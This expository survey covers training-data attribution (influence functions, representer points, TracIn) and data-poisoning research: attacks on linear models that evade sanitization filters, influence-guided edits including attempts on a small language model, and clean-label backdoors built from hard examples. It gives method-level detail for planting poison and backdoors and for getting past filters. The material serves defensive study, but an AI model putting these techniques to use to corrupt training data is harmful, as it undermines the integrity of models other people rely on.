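The influence function needs the Hessian to translate an error into an effect on the final model. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, avoid it with a condition that holds for the last layer of many networks. This layer multiplies a list of features, computed by the earlier layers, by a set of weights. Suppose training adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of those weights, and has reached a point where the gradient is zero. The penalty's gradient, 2λw, must then cancel the average gradient of the losses,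 which gives

w = c₁ · features₁ + … + cₙ · featuresₙ, with cᵢ = −(slope of example i's loss) / (2λn)

The last layer is a weighted sum of the training examples. Each example's coefficient is its prediction error times a constant, so an example with no remaining error contributes nothing. The score of a new input is the sum of its similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by that example's coefficient.

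In a test on photographs of cars and horses, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40 percent of the labels and then corrected them in order of coefficient size. This method found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did. For networks trained without the penalty, they refit the last layer to reproduce the original predictions. For an image classifier, this took less than a minute and matched the original outputs almost perfectly.

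This accounting divides up the finished model among the training examples, but doesn't predict what would happen without one of them. On the line through the origin, with a tiny penalty, the far point's coefficient times its input is three times as large as each near point's, with the opposite sign. The method therefore ranks the far point first, despite its small residual. But removing it has a hundred times the effect of removing a near point, because the other examples' errors, and therefore their coefficients, change once it is gone. The sum also treats the features as given, although the training examples shaped those too.

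### When every loss approaches zero

If a model can get every training example right and training has no such penalty, logistic loss has no minimum, since making the weights longer always lowers it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where training leads in this case. The data must be linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. After t steps of gradient descent the weights are

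w(t) = ŵ · log t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

The length of the weights goes to infinity, but their direction converges to that of ŵ, the separator that makes the smallest margin in the data as large as possible. An example's margin is its score for the correct label divided by the length of the weights.

The proof depends on how fast an example's pull shrinks as its score grows. For two examples with margins of 1 and 2, the pulls are 0.27 and 0.12 when the weights have length 1, so the worse-fitted example pulls about twice as hard. At length 10 it pulls about 22,000 times as hard, although both pulls are now tiny. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, called support vectors, contribute to the direction, and removing any other example would leave the limit unchanged.

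Here, unlike on the regression line, ranking examples by their loss after training does identify the ones that matter. Only the order is informative, because the support vectors' losses also go to zero. A mislabelled email that the model barely fits may be a support vector and still affect the direction, even with a loss of 0.0001.

Real training runs stop well short of this limit. After t steps, the distance to the final direction is generally proportional to 1/log t, so halving the distance left after a thousand steps takes a million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it. Soudry and colleagues note that the Adam optimizer leads to a different solution. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine learning research, cites Lyu and Li's 2020 extension of the result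 to deep networks whose output scales in a regular way with their parameters. Lyu and Li saw margins keep growing in image classifiers after the training error had reached zero.

### Adding up the training steps

Pruthi and colleagues take a different route from the single step to the final model. They approximate TracIn, their running total of an example's effects, with gradients:

TracIn = sum over those steps of α · (gradient of the test loss) · (gradient of the example's loss)

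Each term in TracIn's sum approximates the drop in test loss caused by that training step. When the model trains on one example at a time, the exact drops for all training examples add up to the total reduction in test loss over training. In a digit classifier, the approximate drops had a correlation of 0.978 with the exact ones. TracIn doesn't require an inverse Hessian or a model at a minimum of its training loss.

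Storing every step is impractical, so Pruthi and colleagues use a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, and evaluate both gradients at each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that using checkpoints may reduce accuracy. The choice of checkpoint matters because gradients shrink during training. In the digit classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than scores from the last checkpoint did.

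Their experiment with mislabelled photographs shows why. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave a tenth of the images the wrong label that a trained model rated most likely. A network trained on this set fitted 99.6 percent of the labels, so it must have memorized at least 96 percent of the wrong ones. The fifth of the images with the highest self-influence according to TracIn contained more than 80 percent of the mislabelled ones, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. Those two methods use only the finished model, which had already fitted most of the wrong labels, while TracIn also used checkpoints at which the errors were probably still large.

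TracIn can also err in the other direction. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites a finding by Barshan and colleagues that such methods overestimate the influence of some outliers because their gradients are so large. It also reports that practitioners often use only the last checkpoint to save computation. A common remedy for the overestimates is to scale every gradient to the same length before comparing them, so that the scores depend on the gradients' directions and not their lengths.

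### Groups of examples and deep networks

Estimates for single examples can miss the effect of a related group. Adding a second point at (10, 0) to the regression data changes the slope to 0.015. Removing either far point raises the slope by only 0.014, to 0.029. Removing both raises it to 1, a change 34 times the sum of the two separate effects. As with the near-identical mislabelled emails, the loss on either point is low even when that point is left out of the fit, because the remaining copy keeps the error on it to just 0.29. Detecting the pair would require leaving out both points at once.

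*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes further difficulties with deep networks. The influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but networks are rarely trained to convergence, and their loss surfaces often have flat or downward-curving directions. The usual fix is to add a constant to the Hessian, which changes the quantity that the formula estimates. Influence also varies between training runs, so retraining the model gives a noisy standard for checking the estimates.

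To see what influence scores pick up, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For each of several grammatical patterns and facts, they also trained a model with every sentence containing it removed from the data, to confirm that the original model had learned it from those sentences. They then tested whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly for the original model. On average, the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but they didn't always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method, model size and subject.

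Earlier results for facts were weaker. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Chang and colleagues in which a keyword search was better than an influence method at finding documents that supported a fact. In another study, of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, the supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. A likely cause is that standard scores favour training texts that share the query's words over texts that share its meaning. *Concept Influence*, a method from the research organization FAR.AI, addresses this problem. A low score for a supporting document isn't always an error, though, because hundreds of other documents may state the same fact.

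More direct evidence comes from using the scores to choose which data to remove or reweight. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues, who removed influential sentences that supported a grammatical rule only indirectly. This lowered the model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting data. For poisoning, *Delta-Influence* reports that two leading methods, EK-FAC and TRAK, often fail to trace a model's abnormal behaviour to the poisoned examples that caused it.

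More faithful estimates are possible but take more computation. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia edits affect language models, describes a method called MAGIC, which calculates derivatives backwards through the whole training run. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many queries.

### Editing training data with influence estimates

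An influence function can also estimate how a small edit to a training example would change the model, which makes it useful to an attacker. Koh and Liang tested this on a classifier of dogs and fish, with 1,800 training images and only the last layer trained. For 57 percent of the 591 test images that the classifier got right, an invisible change to a single training image flipped the answer. With changes to ten training images per test image, the attack worked on all but one.

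Koh and Liang found that ambiguous or mislabelled images were good ones to edit, because the model's high loss on them made them influential. One edited photograph contained both a dog and a fish. The model gave its label a probability of 77 percent, the lowest in the training set, and changing this one image flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of a particular dog. The edits also pushed images in directions in which the training data varied little, so other examples did little to constrain the model there. They expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

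Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, extend this to networks in which every layer is trained. The attacker has a similar model and can edit a small share of the training data, but adds no explicit examples of the target behaviour. Infusion first uses EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, to find the training examples with the most influence on the target. It then calculates small edits to those examples and retrains the model to test whether the edits have the predicted effect.

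Rosser and colleagues tested their attack, Infusion, in 2,000 trials on CIFAR-10. In each trial, they edited 100 of 45,000 training images and tried to make the model assign a chosen class to one test image. The probability of that class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average. The chosen class was already the model's top answer in 10 percent of trials before the attack and became the top answer in 37 percent, so the attack flipped about 30 percent of the others. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, and editing randomly chosen images worked much less well than editing influential ones. Inserting 100 copies of the test image with the wrong label was more effective than Infusion, but people can spot such copies much more easily.

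The results on text were weak. Rosser and colleagues trained a language model with about 8 million parameters on short children's stories, and tried to make it predict one animal's name where another was correct. They edited 100 stories, replacing roughly a tenth of the tokens in each. The chosen animal's probability generally rose, but it became more probable than the correct one at only about 0.1 percent of positions. In a separate test on simple ciphers, the attack had little effect where the model was already confident, and worked best at strengthening tendencies the model already had.

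Most of these figures also depend on the retraining being short. The CIFAR-10 models trained on the original images for nine epochs, or passes through the data, and on the edited ones only in the tenth. When Rosser and colleagues started the retraining earlier, the effect generally shrank, as expected, because the attack relies on an estimate that is accurate only near the parameters at which it was calculated. They conclude there is no good evidence that current versions of the attack would survive a full pretraining run or the fine-tuning that follows it.

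## Poisoning linear models with the worst-fitted points a filter allows, 2012 to 2022

The derivatives behind influence functions can help an attacker design a new training point as well as edit an existing one. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how much damage one such point can do. They trained classifiers on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. The attacker copies an image of a 7, labels it 1 and adds it to the training set, then gradually changes its pixels in whatever direction most increases the classifier's loss on 500 other images. In the example runs, this one image raised the error rate from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The mislabelled copy did much less harm before its pixels were changed. Results varied a lot between runs, partly because the data sets were small.

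The classifiers were support vector machines, which minimize the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − hy), plus a penalty on long weight vectors. The hinge loss is zero when the score is at least 1 on the correct side, and otherwise rises linearly. A point's pull is therefore either 0 or 1, so a point with a loss of 50 pulls no harder than one with a loss of 0.5. But a point with extreme inputs can move the weights far. Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the point could move, because otherwise the loss it caused could grow without bound.

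### An optimization problem inside another

The attacker's task has two levels:

choose P to maximize the test loss of ŵ, where ŵ minimizes the training loss on the clean data and P together

The attacker first chooses P, the set of poisoned points, and the learner then fits the combined data. Such problems are called bilevel. They are hard because the poisoned points affect the test loss only through the trained parameters, so evaluating one candidate set exactly takes a full training run. Influence functions can estimate the effect of a small change to a point without retraining, but they require compute-intensive calculations with the inverse Hessian. Even if the learner's problem is convex, so that every local minimum is a global minimum, the attacker's problem generally isn't, and a series of small improvements can end at a mediocre attack.

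In regression, the attacker can also choose the label from a continuous range. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, worked out how to make a poisoned point more damaging by adjusting both its inputs and its label. Each adjustment moves the label further from the line that fits the clean data, because a more distant point pulls the line harder. They tested this on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the predicted dose changed by at least 139 percent for half the patients.

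Jagielski and colleagues also tried a shortcut that relies almost entirely on high loss. It draws random inputs that resemble the training data, moves each feature to one end of its range, and gives each input whichever extreme label produces the larger loss. On house-price data, this took a fraction of a second, while the full optimization took several minutes. The shortcut was usually only slightly less effective.

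### Repeatedly adding the worst permitted point

A defence that stops one attack may not stop a better one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a limit on the damage any attack could do. Their defender discards every point outside a permitted region and trains on the rest. One filter removes points too far from the average of their class. Another uses only each point's position along the line through the two class averages, and removes points too far along it. The attacker knows the filter and the clean data, and adds εn points to the n clean ones.

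To make the problem manageable, Steinhardt and colleagues replace the test loss with the training loss on clean and poisoned data together. The clean training loss is close to the test loss if there is enough data and the model doesn't overfit, and adding the poisoned points' losses can only increase it, because no loss is negative. They also assume that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data. The attacker and the learner now compete over a single quantity:

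M = max over P of min over w of [average clean loss at w + ε × average loss on P at w]

In M, the attacker commits to P and the learner responds. Reversing the order lets the attacker see w first, which can only help the attacker, so it gives an upper bound on M. It also makes the attacker's choice simple. With w fixed, the loss on one poisoned point doesn't depend on the others, so the best choice is the same for all of them: the permitted point with the highest loss at w. The bound is the smallest value, over all w, of

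U(w) = average clean loss at w + ε × (highest loss at w of any permitted point)

To search for this minimum, the algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model and takes a training step on the clean data plus that point. The points it finds make up the attack. If the loss is convex, the gap between the combined loss under this attack and the upper bound shrinks towards zero as the number of points grows, so no other permitted attack could raise the combined loss much further.

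With the hinge loss, the rule chooses the permitted point with the lowest score for its label. It can't be choosing the point with the largest pull, because many points have a pull of 1. A training step on the chosen point adds a multiple of y · x to the weights, which does more to cancel the model's existing weights than a step on any other permitted point would.

The rule can fail to damage a model, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model predicts a single number, 100 clean deliveries all took 20 minutes, and the filter allows any time from 10 to 30 minutes. The attacker adds ten records. When the prediction is slightly above 20, the worst-fitted record allowed is 10, and when it is slightly below, the worst is 30. The rule therefore alternates between them and ends with five of each. If the loss is half the squared error, the total is 500, which is exactly the upper bound, but the model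 still predicts 20 and makes no error on the clean data. Ten records of 30 would give a lower total, about 455, but would move the prediction to 20.9.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested filters that use the true class averages, which a real defender wouldn't know. On two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, none of their attacks raised the test error above 4 percent, even with 30 percent poison. On film reviews from IMDB, 3 percent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews contain almost 90,000 different words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so the attacker has many more ways to construct poisoned points that pass the filter.

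A real filter has to estimate the averages from data that may already contain poison, so an attacker can shift the averages and the region the filter permits. With 30 percent poison, the error on 1s and 7s rose from 1 to 40 percent, although the data set was still safe with 5 percent or less.

### Evading a filter that discards high losses

Discarding the points with the highest loss is an obvious response to the highest-loss rule. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018; journal version 2022) included this among five filters. The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points it fits worst. Two others are the filters based on class averages. The fourth removes points that don't fit the main directions in which the data vary, and the fifth removes points far from their nearest neighbours. Each filter discarded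 5 percent of every class, and the attacker could add 3 percent poison.

The loss filter largely defeated the original rule. Even with some improvements, the attack raised the error on the Enron spam data to only 10 percent. Many of its points still had a high loss after training, as in the delivery example, so the filter could find them.

Koh and colleagues fixed this by first choosing decoy parameters, which have a high test error but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. The attack then adds the point with the highest loss under the current model, choosing only from points with a low loss under the decoy parameters. These points push the model towards the decoy parameters, and their losses fall as it gets there. With this change, the error on the spam data reached 23.7 percent.

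The strongest reported attacks had these effects:

| Data | Test error without poison | Test error with 3 percent poison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogs and fish | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 29.2% |
| Handwritten digits, ten classes | 7.5% | 13.7% |

For the two-class tasks, the last column gives the error under the filter that protected the model best. For the ten-class task, Koh and colleagues reported results for only two filters, and the column gives the error under the better one, the loss filter.

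Decoy parameters also make the attack faster. One version solves directly for points that would make the training gradient zero at the decoy. It took 27 seconds to reach 17 percent error on the spam data, while an attack that followed the gradient of the two-level problem took 286 minutes.

Placing the poisoned points close together lowers their final loss further. A model gains little by fitting one isolated point, but if a hundred points are in the same place, fitting one fits them all. In least squares, this effect has an exact formula. If a point has an error of d under the clean model and the attacker adds m copies of it, the remaining error is

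d / (1 + m · u)

where u is x · S⁻¹ · x, with S calculated from the clean data. With u at 0.1, one copy keeps 91 percent of its original error, ten copies keep 50 percent, and a hundred keep 9 percent, which leaves less than 1 percent of the original squared loss. If a hundred points have the same u but unrelated inputs, each keeps 91 percent of its error.

Grouping poisoned points also gets them past the nearest-neighbour filter, and it needn't weaken the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, any parameters an attacker can reach with many different points can also be reached with the same number of points or fewer, placed at just two locations, one for each class. The proof requires the permitted region for each class to be convex and fixed. Adding a little random noise keeps the points from being exact duplicates.

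A poisoned point needs a high loss under a model trained on clean data, because a point that this model already fits perfectly would change nothing. But it also needs a low loss under the model that the defender uses to filter the data, and the attacker has to predict that model quite precisely. When the defender used logistic loss instead of hinge loss, or made only one training pass over the data, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the attacks still worked against the other four filters.

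A stronger penalty on long weight vectors limits how much any one point can change the model, but it had mixed effects as a defence. When points were filtered by their distance from the class average, a stronger penalty generally raised the test error, probably because the model could no longer fit both the clean and the poisoned points well. But it could make the loss filter more effective, because some poisoned points then kept a high loss.

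### Training only on the best-fitted points

The loss filter measures each point's loss under a model that the poison has already influenced. Trimmed-loss training instead alternates between filtering and fitting. TRIM, by Jagielski and colleagues, fits a regression to a random subset of the data, keeps the n points with the smallest residuals, refits to those, and repeats until the loss stops falling. Since n is the number of clean points, the defender has to know or guess how many are poisoned.

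If TRIM finds the best possible subset, it guarantees a limit on the average loss on the clean points it keeps. Suppose the attacker adds αn points to n clean ones. TRIM keeps n points, so at least (1 − α)n of them are clean. The total loss on the points it keeps is no higher than the clean model's total loss on the n clean points, because TRIM could have chosen that set and that model. The average loss on the clean points it keeps is therefore at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's average loss, or 1.25 times when α is 20 percent. This guarantee holds however the attacker chooses the poison, but it doesn't cover the clean points that TRIM discards.

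TRIM also may not find the best subset. In the earlier example, a line through the origin is fitted to three points at (1, 1) and one at (10, 0). Suppose TRIM keeps three points. If the starting subset leaves out the far point, the first fit has a slope of 1, the far point has a residual of −10, and TRIM permanently excludes it. But three of the four possible starting subsets include the far point. With any of them, the slope is about 0.02, the far point has the smallest residual, and TRIM discards one of the good points instead.

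In tests on health, loan and house-price data, TRIM performed much better than this example might suggest. Its mean squared error was at most about 1 percent higher than that of a model trained on clean data, and sometimes lower. The Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors, sometimes did worse than no defence at all. However, these attacks were designed against an undefended model, without trying to find points that TRIM would keep. Koh and colleagues designed their attacks to get past the filters they tested.

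Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, used the same idea for neural networks. Large networks can eventually fit both good and bad examples, but in several experiments they learned the good ones first. Shen and Sanghavi therefore stopped the first few rounds of training early and discarded the examples with the highest loss at that point. On CIFAR-10 images with 40 percent of the labels systematically wrong, this raised accuracy from 62 to 81 percent, compared with 90 percent for training on the correctly labelled images alone. The method also lowered the success rate of a simple backdoor from over 96 percent to at most 1.3 percent, but it worked poorly without early stopping.

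They also proved that in linear regression, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from an error due to noise. The proof requires that a large enough majority of the points be clean and that the defender keep fewer points than there are clean ones. It covers wrong labels but not manipulated inputs, so it doesn't apply to attacks that rely on leverage.

### The cost to rare honest examples

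A high loss doesn't show whether an example is poisoned or just unusual. If a model predicts a small group of patients badly because they respond differently to a drug, trimming may remove them in the first round. The next model, trained without them, is likely to predict them even worse, so they stay out. Shen and Sanghavi's analysis describes a similar problem in data that combine several true relationships. If one relationship accounts for a larger share of the points than their method keeps, the method can settle on that one and discard examples of the others as it would errors.

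The defender's guess about the amount of poison determines how many clean points are at risk of removal. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with guesses from 0 to 10 percent. TRIM left poison in the data when the guess was too low and removed clean points, sometimes along with useful structure, when it was too high. Both mistakes increased the test error.

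Shen and Sanghavi measured a similar loss of accuracy on a small set of handwritten digits in which 10 percent of the labels were systematically wrong. Training on all the data gave 92.4 percent accuracy. Discarding 15 percent of the data raised this slightly, to 92.7 percent, but discarding 20 percent lowered it to 91.1 percent and discarding 25 percent to 90.6 percent. These are averages over all test images, so they could hide a much larger loss on rare kinds of image.

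### Why the attacks weaken on neural networks

The bound of Steinhardt and colleagues requires a convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The highest-loss rule can still generate poisoned points for a network, but they do little damage. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, compared several attacks on the full set of handwritten digits, with 3 percent poison. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

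| Model | Accuracy without poison | Highest-loss rule | With decoy parameters | Lu and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.55 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04% | None | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | None | 0.06 | 1.11 |

Lu and colleagues give two reasons. First, the highest-loss rule maximizes the loss on clean and poisoned data together, which may not reflect the damage on test data. Second, the version with decoy parameters relies on convexity, and good decoys are hard to find for neural networks.

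Memorization is probably another reason. A linear model can fit a poisoned point only by changing weights that also affect other inputs. A large network has enough parameters to fit an outlier while barely changing its predictions on other inputs. The poisoned point's loss may then go from high before training to low afterwards, as the attacker wants, without raising the test error.

Lu and colleagues returned to the two-level problem. Their attack trains a separate network to turn ordinary training images into poisoned ones without changing their labels, and uses second derivatives to estimate how the victim's parameters will change. Because it produces all the poisoned images together, its running time doesn't grow with their number. On CIFAR-10, 3 percent poison lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 94.95 to 89.41 percent, which roughly doubled its errors. Flipping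 labels lowered accuracy by only 0.16 points.

The attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure. Lu and colleagues found that some earlier attacks became less effective as the training set grew, even when the share of poison stayed the same, so results from a thousand images may overstate the danger to a model trained on many more. They distinguish such attacks from altering most or all of an existing data set, which gives the attacker much more control.

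Causing one particular mistake may take far less poison than lowering a network's accuracy on all inputs, which requires changing its behaviour broadly. Koh and colleagues cite a 2018 attack in which about 50 added images were enough to change a model's answer on a single test image.

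## Backdoors with correct labels: making inputs hard to classify

A backdoor attack needs few poisoned examples if the attacker can mislabel them. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the original 2017 backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The attack added a black-and-white pattern to one corner of randomly chosen images and labeled them all as one target class, such as "bird". It worked with 75 poisoned images among 50,000.

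The wrong labels also make such an attack easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to measure the loss on a training set that contained 100 poisoned images. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas 300 images picked at random would contain fewer than one on average. Anyone who looked at these 20 could see that their labels were wrong. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a backdoor that works when every label is correct.

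### Why a trigger on ordinary images fails

The simplest clean-label backdoor adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, and it hardly works. On CIFAR-10, even with the trigger on 1,250 of the target class's 5,000 training images, the attack success rate exceeded 50 percent for only one of the ten classes. Turner and colleagues explain that the model can classify these images by their content, so training does little to link the trigger to the label. They also point out that gradient descent gives more weight to badly predicted inputs, so harder images should have more effect.

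A model with a single score illustrates the difference. Suppose the content of an image gives it a score, and a positive score means the target class. The trigger adds a weight b, which starts at zero, to this score. For simplicity, the clean images keep all the other weights fixed, and training continues until each poisoned image has a score of 4, a 98 percent probability of the target class. The last column shows the result of adding the trigger to a new image from another class, with a content score of −4.

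| Poisoned training image | Score from content alone | b after training | Probability of the target class for the new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, unaltered | 4 | 0 | 2% |
| Correct label, content blurred away | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| Correct label, content altered towards another class | −2 | 6 | 88% |
| Wrong label | −4 | 8 | 98% |

The unaltered image has an initial prediction error of 0.02, so b hardly changes. The image altered towards another class has an initial error of 0.88, which makes its initial gradient on b about 49 times as large. Its content counts against its label, so b has to grow large enough to outweigh that content. A weight that large can also outweigh the content of many test images.

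### Two ways to make an image harder

Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify while keeping their labels believable. Their first method blends an image towards another class using a generative adversarial network, a model trained to turn short lists of numbers into realistic images. To blend a frog towards a horse, for example, they find the list that best reproduces each picture, then generate an image from a point a fifth of the way from the frog's list to the horse's. The result still looks like a frog and keeps that label.

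The second method makes small changes to the pixels, chosen to raise the loss on the correct label as much as possible. Attackers normally use these changes, called adversarial perturbations, to fool a trained model, but here they make the image hard to classify during training. The attacker calculates them on a surrogate model. Turner and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 300, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. Spread evenly, this would change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.

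With both methods, larger changes to the images made the attack succeed more often but made the labels less plausible. Turner and colleagues limited the size of the changes, and every image they inspected within those limits still matched its label.

With 75 perturbed images (1.5 percent of the target class and 0.15 percent of the training set), the attack succeeded more than 50 percent of the time for half the classes. Adding the same trigger to 75 unaltered images was ineffective. These models were trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping images. A fainter trigger failed with 75 images but worked with 300, or 6 percent of the class.

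Augmentation made a trigger in one corner almost useless, because cropping could remove it. When the trigger was in all four corners, augmentation raised the attack's success rate. Turner and colleagues suggest that augmentation makes the whole task harder, so the model relies more on the trigger. An attacker can also poison the training data with a faint trigger and use a stronger one at test time. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded on more than 20 percent of test images, the full-strength trigger succeeded on nearly all test images.

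Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 87 percent without augmentation and 92 percent with it, except when an attack poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The model then relied completely on the trigger and misclassified every ordinary image of that class, probably because it had no clean images of the class to learn from.

The attack was weaker when the surrogate was a different type of network from the victim's and was trained on different photographs, but it still worked much better than adding the trigger to unaltered images.

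### Loss with and without the trigger

To test their explanation, Turner and colleagues measured the loss on 300 poisoned images of automobiles throughout training, both with the trigger and with it removed. With the trigger, the loss was similar to that of clean images, and often much lower. Without it, the loss stayed high to the end of training. Poisoned images from the other classes gave the same result.

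In the single-score model, the altered image ends with a loss of 0.02 with the trigger and 2.13 without it. The difficult content causes a large error, which increases the trigger's weight. The larger weight then reduces the error, leaving little from which the model could learn to classify the content correctly. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the low loss, which some detection methods treat as a warning sign.

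Making an image harder to classify helps the attack only up to a point. Turner and colleagues added random noise to images of dogs before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack more effective, but a lot made it ineffective. They suggest that an image without recognizable content teaches the model only a weak link to the trigger, because no other content competes with the trigger during training. The clear content of a test image then overrides that link. This would also explain why blending was less effective than perturbation, since the blended images tended to be blurry. The second row of the table shows a mild case of the same problem.

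### Choosing hard examples

Some training images are already hard to classify, so an attacker can select these instead of altering images to make them hard. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2022) selected such images for attacks with wrong labels. They measured difficulty by the forgetting count, which is the number of times during training that the model's prediction matches an example's label at one check but not at the next. Earlier researchers had used this count to study ordinary training.

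On CIFAR-10, the model never forgot 66 percent of the poisoned images, forgot 17 percent once and forgot the remaining 17 percent at least twice. Xia and colleagues then removed poisoned images and retrained the model. Removing up to 40 percent, starting with the least forgotten, barely changed the attack success rate, while removing images at random lowered it from the start. The success rate fell quickly once they had removed more than 60 percent and so began removing images that the model had forgotten at least once.

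Choosing images that the model tends to forget, rather than random ones, reduced the number of poisoned images needed for the same success rate on CIFAR-10 by 25 to 53 percent. When the attacker didn't know the victim's network or training settings, the reduction ranged from 9 to 59 percent across two data sets.

A high forgetting count doesn't simply mean high loss. When the target class was "truck", many of the chosen images were automobiles, which presumably have lower loss under that label than frogs. The mix of classes didn't explain the result, because random images with the same mix worked no better than other random images.

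Xia and colleagues also found that adding more poisoned images didn't increase the number that the model forgot more than once. They think this is because the model learns an easy trigger faster when more images contain it, so differences between the images no longer show. The difficulty of a poisoned example therefore depends on the others in the training set.

Gao, Li and colleagues applied the idea to correctly labelled images in 2023. According to *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), Gao's group trained a surrogate model on the whole data set and ranked images by loss, gradient size or forgetting count. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares these three scores. The patch trigger covers a small area, the blended trigger is a faint picture over the whole image, and the colour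 trigger reduces the number of shades of blue. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Data and share poisoned | Trigger | Random | Loss | Gradient size | Forgetting count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1% | Patch | 37.2 | 52.7 | 52.6 | 71.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | Blended | 53.4 | 59.4 | 58.5 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | Colour | 1.4 | 28.0 | 38.3 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.2% | Patch | 7.5 | 17.8 | 25.3 | 59.4 |
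| CIFAR-100, 0.2% | Blended | 40.5 | 46.6 | 53.0 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5% | Patch | 51.5 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5% | Blended | 65.6 | 70.4 | 72.5 | 73.3 |

All three scores beat random choice in every comparison, and the forgetting count did best in six of the seven. On CIFAR-10, it led the next best score by 12 to 36 percentage points. Its advantage nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100 at the higher poisoning rate, where gradient size once did slightly better. Each class in CIFAR-100 contains only 1 percent of the data, so poisoning 0.5 percent means using half the target class, and any two methods will choose many of the same images.

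Loss may do worse because a fully trained surrogate can have memorised some of the hard images, while the forgetting count, like TracIn, also reflects earlier stages of training. It may also do worse because images with hardly any recognizable content can have a high loss, and the noise experiment suggests that such images are a poor choice.

Wu and colleagues combined the forgetting count with a measure of which wrong classes the model assigns to an image, preferring images that it confuses with many classes about equally often. On CIFAR-10, the best of their four versions raised the attack's success rate from 72 to 82 percent for the patch and from 71 to 85 percent for the blended trigger, though one version did slightly worse on the patch than forgetting counts alone. A plausible reason for the improvement is that the trigger has to override the features of every other class, not just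 one.

Nguyen and colleagues gave the attacker much less information. Their attacker supplies the images for one class and sees neither the other classes nor the victim's model, so they can't train an ordinary surrogate. Instead, they use a publicly available network trained on other data to measure how far each image is from its nearest neighbours in the same class. The images with the greatest distances count as the hardest. This score had a correlation of 0.50 with a more direct measure of difficulty, the size of the prediction error under a model trained on the full data.

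Nguyen and colleagues combined this selection with an existing attack called Narcissus, which optimizes the trigger itself. With 25 poisoned images from CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 13 percent for easy images, 56 percent for random ones and 90 percent for hard ones. All three cases used correct labels and the same method of making the trigger, so this is fairly direct evidence that poisoning harder images makes the attack more effective.

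The benefit was much smaller on a set of traffic signs. With a patch on 5 percent of the target class, choosing hard images raised the attack's success rate only from 6 percent to between 7 and 10 percent. In the same experiments, a variant that used a surrogate trained on unrelated photographs sometimes did worse than choosing images at random. A plausible reason is that neither the public network nor the surrogate predicts well which traffic signs are hard for the victim's model to classify.

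### Choosing a set instead of ranking examples

All these methods score each example separately and select the highest-scoring ones. Two papers from August and September 2026 question this approach, because the model may learn the same thing from all the selected examples.

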